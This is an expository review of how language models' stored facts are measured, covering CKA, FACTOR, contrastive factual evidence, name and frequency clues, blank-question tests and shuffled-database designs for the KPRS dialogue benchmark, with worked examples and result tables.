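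The fall from 48.10 to 17.09 per cent is better evidence that CKA can detect stored facts. The baseline is the original T5, and neither the templates used in the test sentences nor the false relations appeared in CaliNet's training. CaliNet must therefore have raised the objects' probability more in the true statements than in the false ones.

Dong and colleagues also measured exact match, the share of items for which the model restores the right object word for word. T5-base scored only 0.63 per cent before correction and 81.65 per cent with CaliNet. The lower figure seems to cover the same full set of items as the false rate, not only the facts that had failed CKA and needed correcting. The percentages for 100 facts match whole numbers of items out of 158, apparently because some facts have several test sentences. The false rate corresponds to 76 of the 158 items and the 0.63 per cent to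 one.

On that reading, T5-base passed 82 items before correction but restored the object in only one. With CaliNet, it passed 131 and restored 129. Exact match is strict, since it would mark "France" wrong if the listed neighbour of Germany was the Czech Republic. Even so, the original model's 82 passes are weak evidence that it could produce those facts.

### When the false statements are badly chosen

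The relation "native language" shows how much CKA depends on its templates. The true template was "The native language of [X] is [Y]", and the false ones used "cannot speak", "have learned" and "is teaching". The average score over 1,000 facts was 13.92, which Dong and colleagues consider surprisingly high and an overestimate of what T5 knows. They explain that the last two templates have a wider scope than the true one. People learn and teach many things besides languages, so any particular language is less probable in those templates.

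A made-up example shows why such a score can be high without the fact. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities for a person whose native language is French:

| Object | "native language of X is" | "X is teaching" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.30 | 0.020 | 15.0 |
| German | 0.10 | 0.007 | 14.3 |

French and German both get high scores, mainly because the first template requires a language and the second doesn't. A tester could catch this by scoring a few wrong objects in the same templates and checking that the right one scores clearly higher. The false statements must also be false, but the statement that a native speaker of French teaches French may well be true.

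Dong and colleagues also had three people write 50 new test facts, each with one true sentence and three false ones. This time the false sentences kept the relation and changed the object, as KPRS does. CaliNet reduced the false rate by 35.61 per cent on these sentences.

### The same facts in twenty languages

In a larger study, *Polyglot or Not?*, Schott, Furman and Bhat (2023) also changed the object. A model passed an item if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the average probability of the wrong ones. After "Paris is the capital of", for example, "France" is right and "Italy" is wrong. They cleaned up 26,254 English facts and machine-translated them into 19 other languages, for a total of 303,000 statements.

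| Model | Average accuracy over 20 languages (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B | 79.31 |
| Multilingual BERT | 62.00 |
| BLOOM-7B | 57.70 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 56.03 |
| mT5-XL | 52.51 |
| Random choice | 50 |

In English, LLaMA-33B scored 89.40 per cent. It used the same weights for all 20 languages, so it had probably stored some of the facts it missed in other languages but could not easily retrieve them in those languages. The size of this effect is uncertain because the languages do not cover exactly the same facts (each fact appears in only 12 of the 20 on average) and some translations may be poor.

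Schott and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer. This avoids comparing names of different lengths, but the first token may be a poor guide to the rest. If both names began with "New", they could get the same score even when the model strongly favoured one of them. LLaMA did worse in languages written in Cyrillic. The first token in those languages may be only a small part of a word, which could explain the result, but so could differences in the amount of useful training text. LLaMA's accuracy in a language correlated strongly (r = 0.78) with the number of different test subjects mentioned on an average Wikipedia page in that language.

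Changing the object also brings back the frequency bias that Dong and colleagues had tried to remove. For example, LLaMA placed Cape Monaco in Europe instead of Antarctica. Schott and colleagues note that the cape's Wikipedia page mentions many European people and places, and suggest that these associations outweighed the correct continent. If so, LLaMA could have made the wrong choice even if the fact was in its training data.

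### FACTOR and its edited sentences

FACTOR (Factual Assessment via Corpus Transformation), which Muhlgay and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses sentences from real documents instead of the short template sentences used in CKA and its multilingual version. The model receives the document up to a chosen sentence and assigns a probability to each of four versions of that sentence, one true and three false. It scores a point if the true version has the highest average log-probability per token, so random choice scores 25 per cent.

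InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, wrote the false versions. It first described the edit and then wrote out the edited sentence, which kept most of the changes small. In one example, a man named Donne finishes a term as Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands and becomes Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. One false version changes the year to 1987, and another has him decline the post. A third has him become Queen's Representative, the job he has just left, so a model could reject it from the context alone.

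Two filters then removed unsuitable versions. The first kept an edited sentence only if a separate model, trained to recognise contradictions, gave a probability above 0.6 that the sentence contradicted the original. For changes to pronouns the threshold was 0.3, because 0.6 rejected most of them. The second filter used a small GPT-2 model to measure fluency. The edited sentence's average log-probability per token could be at most 0.2 below the original's, a looser condition than the one in KPRS.

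A margin of 0.2 nats per token allows a total difference of 5 nats over a 25-token sentence, so the false version can be about 148 times less probable than the true one and still pass. The model could therefore make some correct choices because the original is worded more naturally.

Muhlgay and colleagues checked a sample of the false versions from each of three collections by hand. They then tested 17 models of up to 66 billion parameters. The table gives the results of the check and the best scores as percentages.

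| Collection | Questions | Actually false | Fluent | Self-consistent | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2,994 | 97.6 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 58.0 | GPT-NeoX-20B |
| News | 1,036 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | OPT-66B |
| Expert answers | 236 | 97.5 | 96.7 | 83.8 | 55.9 | OPT-30B |

Nearly all the versions meant to be false were false, but about one in eight contradicted itself (one in six for expert answers). If a sentence says that a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2009, a model can reject it without knowing anything about them.

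### Correct choices about events the models had not read about

OPT-66B got its highest score on the news articles, where it chose the true sentence in 68.1 per cent of cases, compared with 57.7 per cent on Wikipedia. This score is the hardest to explain as recall. The articles appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so that data cannot have included the events they report. None of the models had trained on the documents in the other two collections either, though the same facts may have appeared elsewhere in their training data.

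Muhlgay and colleagues offer two explanations, which they did not test. Related documents in the training data may contain some of the facts, such as background about a company or politician in the news. The earlier part of the article may also imply the right version. They suspect that this happens more in news, because a news article usually stays with one event. Either way, a high FACTOR score does not prove that the model has stored the particular sentences in the test.

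Supplying extra text also raises the score. When Muhlgay and colleagues placed relevant Wikipedia passages before the prompt, every GPT-Neo and OPT model they tried scored higher on the Wikipedia collection, although its weights stayed the same. FACTOR measures how well a model picks out true sentences using any information available to it, including text in the prompt.

### What the models wrote after choosing

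Muhlgay and colleagues also examined whether a model's correct choices predict what it will write. They compared OPT-66B with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Wikipedia text is about equally predictable to both models (perplexities of 7.6 and 7.4), but OPT-66B scored 57.7 per cent on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR and GPT-J scored 53.5.

The researchers paired each true sentence with one false version. For each model, they took 100 pairs it had judged correctly and 100 it had judged wrongly. They gave the model the document and the part of the sentence before the two versions differ, and had it write three continuations, for 1,200 outputs in all. People marked whether each output agreed with the fact in question, contradicted it or didn't mention it.

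| Model and its earlier choice | True (%) | False (%) | Not mentioned (%) | True among relevant outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B, correct | 21.4 | 24.5 | 54.1 | 46.6 |
| OPT-66B, wrong | 2.1 | 42.8 | 55.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-J, correct | 11.3 | 26.3 | 62.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-J, wrong | 5.4 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 10.5 |

When a model's output was relevant to the fact, it was more likely to be true if the model had chosen correctly than if it had chosen wrongly, about ten times as likely for OPT-66B and about three times for GPT-J. But both models still wrote more false statements than true ones about facts they had chosen correctly. The choice test compared the true version with only one alternative.

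The sizes of these differences are less certain. Muhlgay and colleagues discarded 14.5 per cent of the samples because of faulty text or pairs that did not contradict each other. If they discarded equal shares from each group, OPT-66B's figure of 4.6 per cent comes from only about five true outputs. Each pair produced three outputs, so the outputs are not independent.

### Newer scores and what they leave open

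The best FACTOR scores from 2023 are now out of date. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) tested newer open models in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*. The table gives their results, in per cent, for unmodified models.

| Model | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 60.5 | 74.0 |
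| Mistral-7B | 60.6 | 75.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 75.6 |

LLaMA-3.1-8B beats the much older LLaMA-7B by 5.6 points on Wikipedia and by 17.4 on news. The newer model's training data may have included the news articles or later accounts of the same events. The model may also be better at using clues in the text. Both explanations fit the scores, and the argument that the events could not have appeared in the training data does not hold for a model trained on later text.

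A model's score can also change while its weights stay the same. Sakai and colleagues adjusted the final predictions by contrasting them with those of an earlier layer. Their method of choosing that layer raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's score on Wikipedia from 63.9 to as much as 67.4 per cent. The weights had not changed, so the usual scoring had failed to bring out some of the stored facts, or the adjustment helped the model use clues in the text. The same kind of adjustment lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 1 to 1.3 points.

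Results from different papers are hard to compare. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) reports 58.71 per cent on Wikipedia and 68.56 per cent on news for LLaMA3-8B with a method meant to improve factual accuracy. Both scores are lower than those of the unmodified LLaMA-3.1-8B in the table, but the models are different versions and the testing set-up may also differ.

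Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, found that models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families typically scored 60 to 70 per cent. They also tested search models that other developers had made by training these language models further. The ones that turn each text into a list of numbers, so that a program can find similar texts, mostly scored 25 to 35 per cent, close to chance.

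Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the further training eroded factual knowledge. But they also changed how they scored the answers, using perplexity for the language models and, for most of the search models, the similarity between the document and each version of the sentence. All four versions are about the same subject, so similarity may barely distinguish them even if the facts are still in the weights. Testing whether the facts were gone would require a method that could draw them out of the further-trained weights if they were still there.

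### One claim under two descriptions

A more recent proposal avoids writing false versions altogether. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, score the same claim twice, once after a description of factual statements and once after a description of non-factual ones. If y is the claim and z₁ and z₀ are the two descriptions, their measure, Contrastive Factual Evidence (CFE), is

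CFE(y) = log P(y | z₁) − log P(y | z₀)

A positive value means that the claim is more probable as a factual statement. Like CKA, CFE keeps the scored text fixed and changes its context, but in CFE the fixed text is the whole claim. A rare name or an awkward phrase should lower both probabilities by similar amounts, so most of its effect cancels. Srey and colleagues divide by the number of tokens and average over five pairs of descriptions.

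They then convert the evidence into a probability that the claim is true:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(CFE + a)))

Here a is the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true before one looks at it. If half the claims are true, a is 0. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, provided that the model's two probabilities are accurate. They won't be, but only the difference between their errors matters. If both errors have the same mean and standard deviation s and a correlation ρ, and a is correct, Srey and colleagues show that

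calibration error ≤ (s / (2√2)) · √(1 − ρ)

The difference between the errors has a standard deviation of s · √(2(1 − ρ)), and converting to a probability shrinks any error by at least a factor of four. Dividing the standard deviation by four therefore gives the bound. The probabilities are better calibrated when the errors are more positively correlated.

Calibration means that statements given a 70 per cent probability are true about 70 per cent of the time. Srey and colleagues tested it on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, with Qwen and Gemma models of up to 14 billion parameters. They sorted the statements into ten groups by predicted probability and measured the average gap between the predicted probability and the share that were true.

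| Result | CFE | Best rival on average |
|---|---|---|
| Average calibration gap (lower is better) | 0.115 | 0.129 |
| AUC, averaged over languages | 0.689 | 0.694 |
| AUC in English | 0.778 | 0.744 |

The competing method for calibration is a simple measure based on the probability of the text. For AUC, the chance that a random true claim scores above a random false one, the competing method uses the probabilities of "True" and "False" when the model judges the claim. Contrasting the two descriptions helped, because the probability of the claim after either one alone gave an AUC of only 0.631 or 0.603.

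CFE's lead in calibration comes mainly from Hindi and Thai. The simple rival method was better calibrated in the other six languages. In Hindi, CFE had a very small calibration gap of 0.060, but its AUC was 0.581, only slightly above chance. A model can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative if half the claims are true and it gives every claim a probability of 50 per cent. Srey and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the small gaps partly reflect probabilities compressed towards 50 per cent.

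Dividing the difference in log-probability by the number of tokens can squeeze probabilities towards 50 per cent. If the total log-probability of a ten-token claim is 3 nats higher under the factual description, Bayes' rule with even prior odds gives that description a probability of 95 per cent. Dividing by ten reduces the difference to 0.3 nats and the probability to 57 per cent.

Calibration also depends on the mix of true and false claims. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10 to 90 per cent but kept *a* at 0, the calibration gap rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes. With the correct value of *a*, which someone testing a model's facts usually won't know in advance, the gap fell to as low as 0.04.

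The weak results in Hindi could again mean either that the model lacks the facts or that it can't retrieve them. Srey and colleagues trained a small add-on to a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters so that its CFE for Hindi claims matched its CFE for the English translations. The training data did not show which claims were true. On Hindi claims held back from this training, AUC rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 in English. The model had probably stored some of the facts it had failed to recognise in Hindi, but the add-on may also have learned patterns common to claims on the same topic, since they trained a separate add-on for each topic.

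## Tests of how often the right response can be chosen without the fact

A model can choose the right reply without storing the fact, because other things also affect the probabilities it assigns to the two replies. A place's name may suggest its attributes, or one value may be more common than the other in any conversation. The dialogue may contain the answer, and the way the tester made the false reply may make it recognizable. Such clues probably explain part of the score of plain BART, which chose correctly in more than 70 per cent of KPRS pairs without the database.

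### Names that suggest the answer

Emelin and colleagues print a sample entry for Pizza Hut City Centre, and someone who had never been to Cambridge could guess both its food and its area from the name. The name also affects the storage test, because one of the training sentences places Pizza Hut City Centre in the "centre" area of the city. An adapter that restores the word "centre" may have copied it from the name at the start of the sentence.

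*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) measured how much BERT relied on names in LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank collection. BERT correctly predicted that the native language of the actor Jean Marais was French, but Jean is also a typical French name. For four other French-speaking actors, it predicted Italian (Daniel Ceccaldi), Albanian (Orane Demazis), Spanish (Sylvia Lopez) and English (Annick Alane).

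Poerner and colleagues then used two filters to delete questions whose answers could be guessed from a name. The first removed every question whose answer appears inside the subject's name, as in "Apple Watch". It removed 12 per cent of all questions and 81 per cent of those about manufacturers. The second applied to questions about people. For Jean Marais, for example, they prompted BERT for the language in which "Jean" is a common name, did the same for "Marais", and removed the question if French was among the top three answers for either.

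The comparison model was a version of BERT that received a vector in place of each name. The vector came from a program trained on Wikipedia's text and links, so this version had information about the person or product but could not read the name. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model ranked the right answer first.

| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base with vectors for names |
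|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Without answers contained in names | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| Also without revealing personal names | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

BERT-base lost 9 points, while the version that could not read the names lost less than one, so the deleted questions were not just easier in general. But BERT may also have stored some of the deleted facts, since a model can learn that Jean Marais spoke French even if his name suggests it.

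Adding facts to a model does not remove the effect. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists several models with added facts, and all of them scored lower on the filtered questions. K-Adapter stores facts in adapters, as the KPRS models do, and its score fell from 29.1 to 23.0 per cent on the part of LAMA drawn from T-REx.

The plausibility filter should remove many such clues from KPRS. If a reply says that Pizza Hut serves Italian food, the unmodified BART-Large probably assigns "Italian" a higher probability than "Indian", so the pair fails the filter. The filter is less effective when the reply contains only the restaurant's name and the request for Italian food comes earlier in the dialogue, because its input may not have included the dialogue.

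### Values that are common everywhere

A common answer has an advantage over a rare one, whatever the question. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 chooses correctly between "USA" and "Canada", but it assigns "Canada" the higher probability when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA". A tester who used only "U.S. of A." and "Canada" would conclude that GPT-3 lacks the fact. With only "USA" and "Canada", the tester could not tell whether GPT-3 chose "USA" because it has stored the fact or because the name is familiar.

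Some values in MultiWOZ are far more common than others. In *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021) counted the values recorded for each attribute. Cambridge is the destination in about half of the train dialogues, although there are 13 destinations. For hotel internet, they found 10,023 cases of "yes" and 326 of "no". Days of the week and numbers of guests are spread almost evenly, so knowing how common each value is helps more in guessing some attributes than others.

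Suppose a tester replaces each train destination with one drawn at random from the other 12. A model that always prefers Cambridge, and guesses when neither reply mentions it, is right in the half of the pairs where Cambridge is the true value. In the other half, Cambridge is the false value one time in twelve, and the model is wrong. Its accuracy is

0.5 + 0.5 · (11/12) · 0.5 = 0.73

A model can therefore reach 73 per cent without knowing anything about a particular train. The same kind of preference leads to the wrong reply for the Alexander Bed and Breakfast, which has no free WiFi.

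The plausibility filter does little against this clue, because it could not select against preferences that the models picked up later from MultiWOZ replies.

Qian and colleagues describe a dialogue model that had learned such a preference. The user had mentioned only a day of travel, and the model correctly recorded Wednesday but also added Cambridge as the destination. They also built a test set by replacing names and other values with ones the models had not seen in training, so that "bridge guest house" became "best western of long beach". Accuracy at tracking what the user wanted fell by 29 per cent on this set. They suggest memorised values as a possible cause, but the new names also came from another dataset, and a Cambridge dialogue about a hotel in Long Beach may be harder to follow for other reasons.

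### Patterns in how people write dialogues

The people who wrote the dialogues may have followed habits that a model can learn. *Follow the Knowledge* (Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues, 2023) studied Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of dialogues in which one participant picks a sentence from a pool of about 63 and bases the next message on it. Researchers had built elaborate models to predict this choice, and the paper tried three rules that ignore the content of both the conversation and the sentences.

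| Method | Topics seen in training (%) | New topics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| The collection's original trained model | 22.5 | 12.2 |
| Always the first sentence of the topic's article | 18.1 | 18.9 |
| Each turn, the next sentence of that article | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| The sentence after the one used last | 28.3 | 30.2 |
| Best trained model | 32.9 | 35.5 |

Only two of the 13 trained models with results for new topics beat the last of these rules. People who tried the task on the seen topics scored 17.1 per cent. Many participants had apparently just worked down the list in front of them, and a model that learned this habit would appear to understand the flow of a conversation.

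This task differs from KPRS because all the sentences in the pool are presumably true. But the MultiWOZ workers also wrote their replies with a list of matching entries on screen, and they may have favoured the ones at the top. A model trained on their replies could learn which restaurants people tend to recommend. Emelin and colleagues' rule against training on dialogues that mention the tested entities should limit this.

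A dialogue can also give away the answer more directly, by naming the hotel in an earlier turn or implying what comes next. Such hints may explain how models tested on FACTOR picked true sentences about events later than their training data.

### When the context contradicts memory

In most KPRS pairs, the dialogue and the database should support the same reply, so a correct choice does not show which of them the model used. Making them conflict can show this. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models this way in *Memory vs. Context?*, which repeats and extends an experiment from 2023. Their basic prompt states, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asks what the capital of Poland is. The model relies on memory if it favours Warsaw and on the context if it favours London. They used 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries. One of their two scoring methods compares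 the log-probabilities of the two cities, much as KPRS compares two replies.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected the results. Qwen3-14B never favoured the memorised capital when the question took its usual form, but it did so in 95.0 per cent of cases when the prompt instead continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". This 95-point shift, from the full comparison, is larger than the 80 points that the paper's abstract gives as the maximum. For Qwen3-32B the share rose from 2.1 to 95.2 per cent. For the older GPT-2 models it shifted by only 7 to 16 points.

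Qwen3-14B had the capitals of the world stored when it was given either prompt. Its score of zero with the first wording reflects how much weight it gave the false statement relative to those stored facts. A tester who used only that wording could easily have concluded that the model had not stored the capitals.

To check which models lacked the facts, Fouilhé and colleagues also asked the questions without a false statement. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters never named the right author of a book, so it is unsurprising that they did not rely on memory in that category. For capitals, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters answered at least 85 per cent of the questions correctly, so in those cases a stored fact was competing with the prompt.

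Stating the false capital twice made every Pythia model choose it in 85 to 97 per cent of cases. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of cases in which Pythia-2.8B chose the false capital from 29 to 93 per cent. In one of the Ministral models, the same kind of paragraph lowered that share by 38.8 percentage points. A KPRS dialogue may also contain several turns about something else between the mention of a hotel and the reply, and these results make it hard to predict whether such turns help or hinder the use of a stored fact.

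### The blank-question test

A tester can check whether the wording of the answers gives away the right one by hiding the question and seeing whether a model still picks it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used this test while studying whether removing documents about dangerous biology from the training text keeps a model from learning the subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without those documents, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option biology questions. Always choosing the longest option gets 46 per cent of these questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random choice.

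They then gave three other models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly in 54.67 per cent of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 51.38 and OLMo 2 32B in 50.12. All three were right on the same 405 questions (31.81 per cent), compared with about 179 expected if their successes had been independent. The extra agreement suggests that something in those options led all three models to the right answer.

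O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868. The table shows how their own models, which saw the questions as usual, scored on each group, in per cent.

| Training text | All 1,273 | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 |
| Strong filter | 39.91 | 49.14 | 34.68 |
| Weak filter | 41.16 | 56.79 | 33.87 |

Removing the 405 questions that other models could answer blind lowered the unfiltered model's score by 9.6 points. Its lead over the strongly filtered model shrank from 12.9 points to 8.5, so part of the original lead had come from those questions.

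But the gap between the models was largest on the removed questions, where the unfiltered model led by 24.2 points. It therefore cannot have relied only on tricks that work equally well for both models. A model that knows some biology can sometimes recognise the one true statement among four, even with the question hidden. Deleting every question that a model can answer without seeing it therefore removes some evidence of knowledge as well as the clues in the answer options.

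The results bear on KPRS because its false replies also come from a different process than the true ones. For example, a model can spot a false phone number by a changed digit in the area code without knowing anything about the restaurant. The figure of 31.81 per cent does not apply to KPRS, however, because the three models saw all four options together and could compare them, whereas KPRS scores each reply separately. O'Brien and colleagues also scored the options separately on the 1,076 questions that allowed it, and the filtered models then performed at about chance. The replies in a KPRS pair also share most of their words, so choosing by length would help less.

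The method of deletion also needs to change for pairs, because three models that guess independently will all be right on one question in eight when there are two options, compared with one in 64 when there are four. Deleting every pair that all three get right would therefore remove many sound pairs.

### Scoring the replies without the dialogue

For KPRS, the equivalent of a blank question is to hide the dialogue and score the two replies alone. Holtzman and colleagues included this kind of check in their experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two sizes of GPT-3 on three two-option tests.

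| Test | Smaller model (2.7B), full text | Smaller model, options only | Largest model (175B), full text | Largest model, options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (COPA) | 68.4 | 54.8 | 85.2 | 56.0 |
| Story endings (StoryCloze) | 66.0 | 50.9 | 79.3 | 51.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 58.5 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 37.8 |

On the first two tests, both models scored close to 50 per cent when given only the options, so most of their success came from the accompanying text. On the yes-or-no questions, the smaller model did better without the passage and the question than with them. The two models' scores without them, 62.2 and 37.8 per cent, add up to 100, as they would if one model always preferred "yes" and the other always preferred "no".

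In KPRS, a model can score highly without the dialogue for two reasons. If the reply gives only a phone number, the model can't tell which restaurant is meant without the dialogue, so it must be using a clue if it still chooses correctly. But if the reply names the restaurant, as in one that gives the postcode of Pizza Hut City Centre, a model that knows the postcode should choose correctly with or without the dialogue. The tester therefore has to report results for these two kinds of reply separately.

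### Subtracting a value's general probability

Holtzman and colleagues propose a correction for values that are probable in any context. The tester scores each answer twice, once after the real text x and once after a short neutral text, and subtracts:

corrected score = log P(y | x) − log P(y | neutral text)

In one example, the real text is "The bar closed because" and the neutral text is just "because". The ending "it was crowded" may be a common reason for many things, so the subtraction penalizes it more than "it was 3am", which explains few things other than a bar closing.

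Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.40 that a certain restaurant is in the centre and 0.20 that it is in the north. For an unnamed restaurant, the figures are 0.60 and 0.10. The uncorrected score is higher for the centre. But naming the restaurant lowers the probability of the centre to two-thirds of its general level and doubles that of the north, so the corrected score is higher for the north. If the restaurant is in the north, the correction has revealed a link between the restaurant and its location that was masked by the frequency of the word "centre".

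The correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 85.2 to 89.2 per cent on COPA. It lowered accuracy on some tests, for example from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent on the easier questions of ARC, another science test.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) object in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the correction penalises answers that are right for many questions. By Bayes' rule, the correction gives the highest score to the answer that makes the question most probable. When an answer suits many questions, the probability is divided among them, so each question gets little.

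The penalty can change which response is chosen even when the model assigns one a probability close to 1. Suppose the general probabilities are 0.90 for the centre and 0.01 for the north, and a restaurant's name raises them to 0.95 and 0.02. The name multiplies the centre's probability by about 1.06 and the north's by 2, so the corrected score is higher for the north.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions and found that the correction improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the possible answers. It generally reduced accuracy for models that benefited from seeing the list. KPRS does not show the model the two replies together, so it is closer to the case where the correction helps.

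The correction removes only the effect of general frequency. The word "Pizza" appears in the real context but not in the neutral one, so the corrected score still includes whatever the word suggests about the food. Keeping the restaurant's name in the neutral text would remove that clue, but it would also subtract the stored fact's effect on the score.

### A model that was never taught the facts

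A comparable model without the facts can respond to all of these clues, so its score is a better baseline than 50 per cent. On the questions that remained after the blank-question test, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 34 per cent, where chance is 25. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance but only about 9 above the filtered models. The smaller figure may be slightly too low, because the filter could have missed some relevant documents.

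Plain BART is a less certain baseline because it may already store facts about some of the real restaurants. Those facts would no longer help it if the database were false.

### Reassigning the database

Emelin and colleagues published scripts for shuffling names among the database entries, which could be used to create a false database. If Curry Prince received the entry of Pizza Hut City Centre, it could become the right recommendation for someone who asks for cheap Italian food in the centre, and the originally correct reply would become the incorrect one. A model that relies on the names would recommend Pizza Hut and be marked wrong.

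Suppose that each pair keeps the same two replies and only the labels "correct" and "incorrect" change places. Take a model with fixed preferences, meaning that its choice does not depend on which database its developers taught it. If it chooses the correct reply in a share a of the original pairs, it makes exactly the same choices after the reversal, and every right choice becomes wrong and every wrong one right. Leaving ties aside,

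average accuracy = [a + (1 − a)] / 2 = 1/2

If the labels were swapped, plain BART's score on restaurants would change from 70.8 per cent to 29.2 per cent. This works even if the clues are unknown or unmeasured, because they lower the score under one set of labels by as much as they raise it under the other.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how often a taught fact decides the choice. Train one copy of the model on the original database and another on the shuffled one, and test each with the matching labels. Let k be the share of pairs in which the taught fact decides the choice in both copies. Let h be the share in which a fixed preference decides and favours the reply that was originally correct. In the remaining share, 1 − k − h, a fixed preference favours the other reply. The two accuracies are then

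a₁ = k + h

a₂ = k + (1 − k − h) = 1 − h

Adding them gives a₁ + a₂ = 1 + k, so

k = a₁ + a₂ − 1

This estimate needs no knowledge-free baseline. Unlike the earlier formula, it also does not assume that usable facts are equally common among the pairs plain BART gets right and the pairs it gets wrong.

The shuffle has a useful property here. It changes which restaurant has which entry but not the number of Italian restaurants, so the general frequency of each value in the database stays the same. Other conditions are harder to meet:

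- The same two replies must appear in both versions. If the original pair sets "Italian" against "Chinese" and the new one sets "Indian" against "Italian", a fixed preference need not average 50 per cent. The notes published with the code do not say whether the texts stay the same.
- Phone numbers need new pairs. A number with one altered digit usually belongs to no restaurant, so it cannot become the correct answer under the shuffled database. Using two real numbers would also remove the area-code clue.
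- The dialogue must not contradict the new database. If an earlier turn describes Pizza Hut as Italian, the model faces a conflict between context and memory, and Fouilhé and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could shift the score by tens of points.
- The model must learn both databases equally well. An adapter may find it harder to store that Pizza Hut serves Indian food, which would lower a₂ and make k too small.

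Emelin and colleagues report no results for the shuffled database. Based on their restaurant scores alone, k for the adapters that combine logits could be between 10.7 per cent (if a₂ is 29.2 per cent) and 81.5 per cent (if a₂ is 100 per cent).

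## Comparisons of choosing a fact with generating it and with internal signals

Even with a shuffled database, a correct choice would show only that the model used a stored fact to choose between two replies the tester supplied. When a tourist asks for a train, the system has to write the departure time itself, so the model must rank the right time above every other time it could produce. Researchers have compared choosing with writing, and some have also searched models' internal states for facts that neither choosing nor writing reveals.

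### Winning the pair and losing to a third value

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.20 to the true departure time, 18:15, 0.05 to the distractor, 19:15, and 0.35 to another wrong time, 17:15. It chooses correctly between 18:15 and 19:15. But if it generates the most probable time, it answers 17:15. If it instead samples in proportion to the probabilities, it gives the right time in one reply out of five on average.

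The difference grows with the number of possible values. Let m be that number and r the rank of the right value by probability. If the tester draws the distractor at random from the other m − 1 values, then

chance of a correct choice = (m − r) / (m − 1)

If the right restaurant ranks eleventh out of 110, it beats 99 of the 109 wrong ones, or 91 per cent, in pairwise comparisons, although ten wrong names would come ahead of it in free writing. KPRS is harder than this because its plausibility filter favours strong distractors, but each pair still contains only one. Testing against one distractor at a time helps explain why models tested on FACTOR wrote more false statements than true ones about facts they had chosen correctly, and why the restaurant adapters could raise KPRS scores without improving free writing.

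The same pattern appears at the first token of an answer. Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer so that every first token served once as a right start and once as a wrong one, which cancels any effect of the token itself. Four models continued the right start with more confidence than the wrong one in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, where chance is 50 per cent.

The models did modestly well on this contrastive test. But when the researchers had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters without being told the answer, the correct one usually ranked below the character the model already preferred, even though it ranked above most of the others.

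### Faults that translation systems almost never commit

A paired test can also be wrong in the other direction and report an error that a model would not make. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, demonstrated this with English–German translation. They chose two errors that translation systems almost never make: replacing a noun with the vague word "Ding" (thing), and using the genitive after a preposition that needs the dative, which people do when they try too hard to sound correct. For comparison, they added two errors that systems do make, dropping the negative prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause.

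They tested three large models and three small ones. Each small model was distilled from a large one, meaning it learned from the large model's translations instead of human ones. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the correct translation scored higher, averaged over the three models of each kind.

| Fault | Large models, human text | Large models, machine text | Distilled models, human text | Distilled models, machine text |
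|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague noun | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Wrong genitive | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Dropped "un-" | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Missing clause | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

The distilled models seemed to favour "Ding" in 5.3 per cent of cases when the pairs were made from human translations, but in only 1.3 per cent when they were made from the output of four commercial translation systems. The same change reduced the apparent error rate for the dropped prefix, a mistake that systems do make, from 21.7 to 6.1 per cent.

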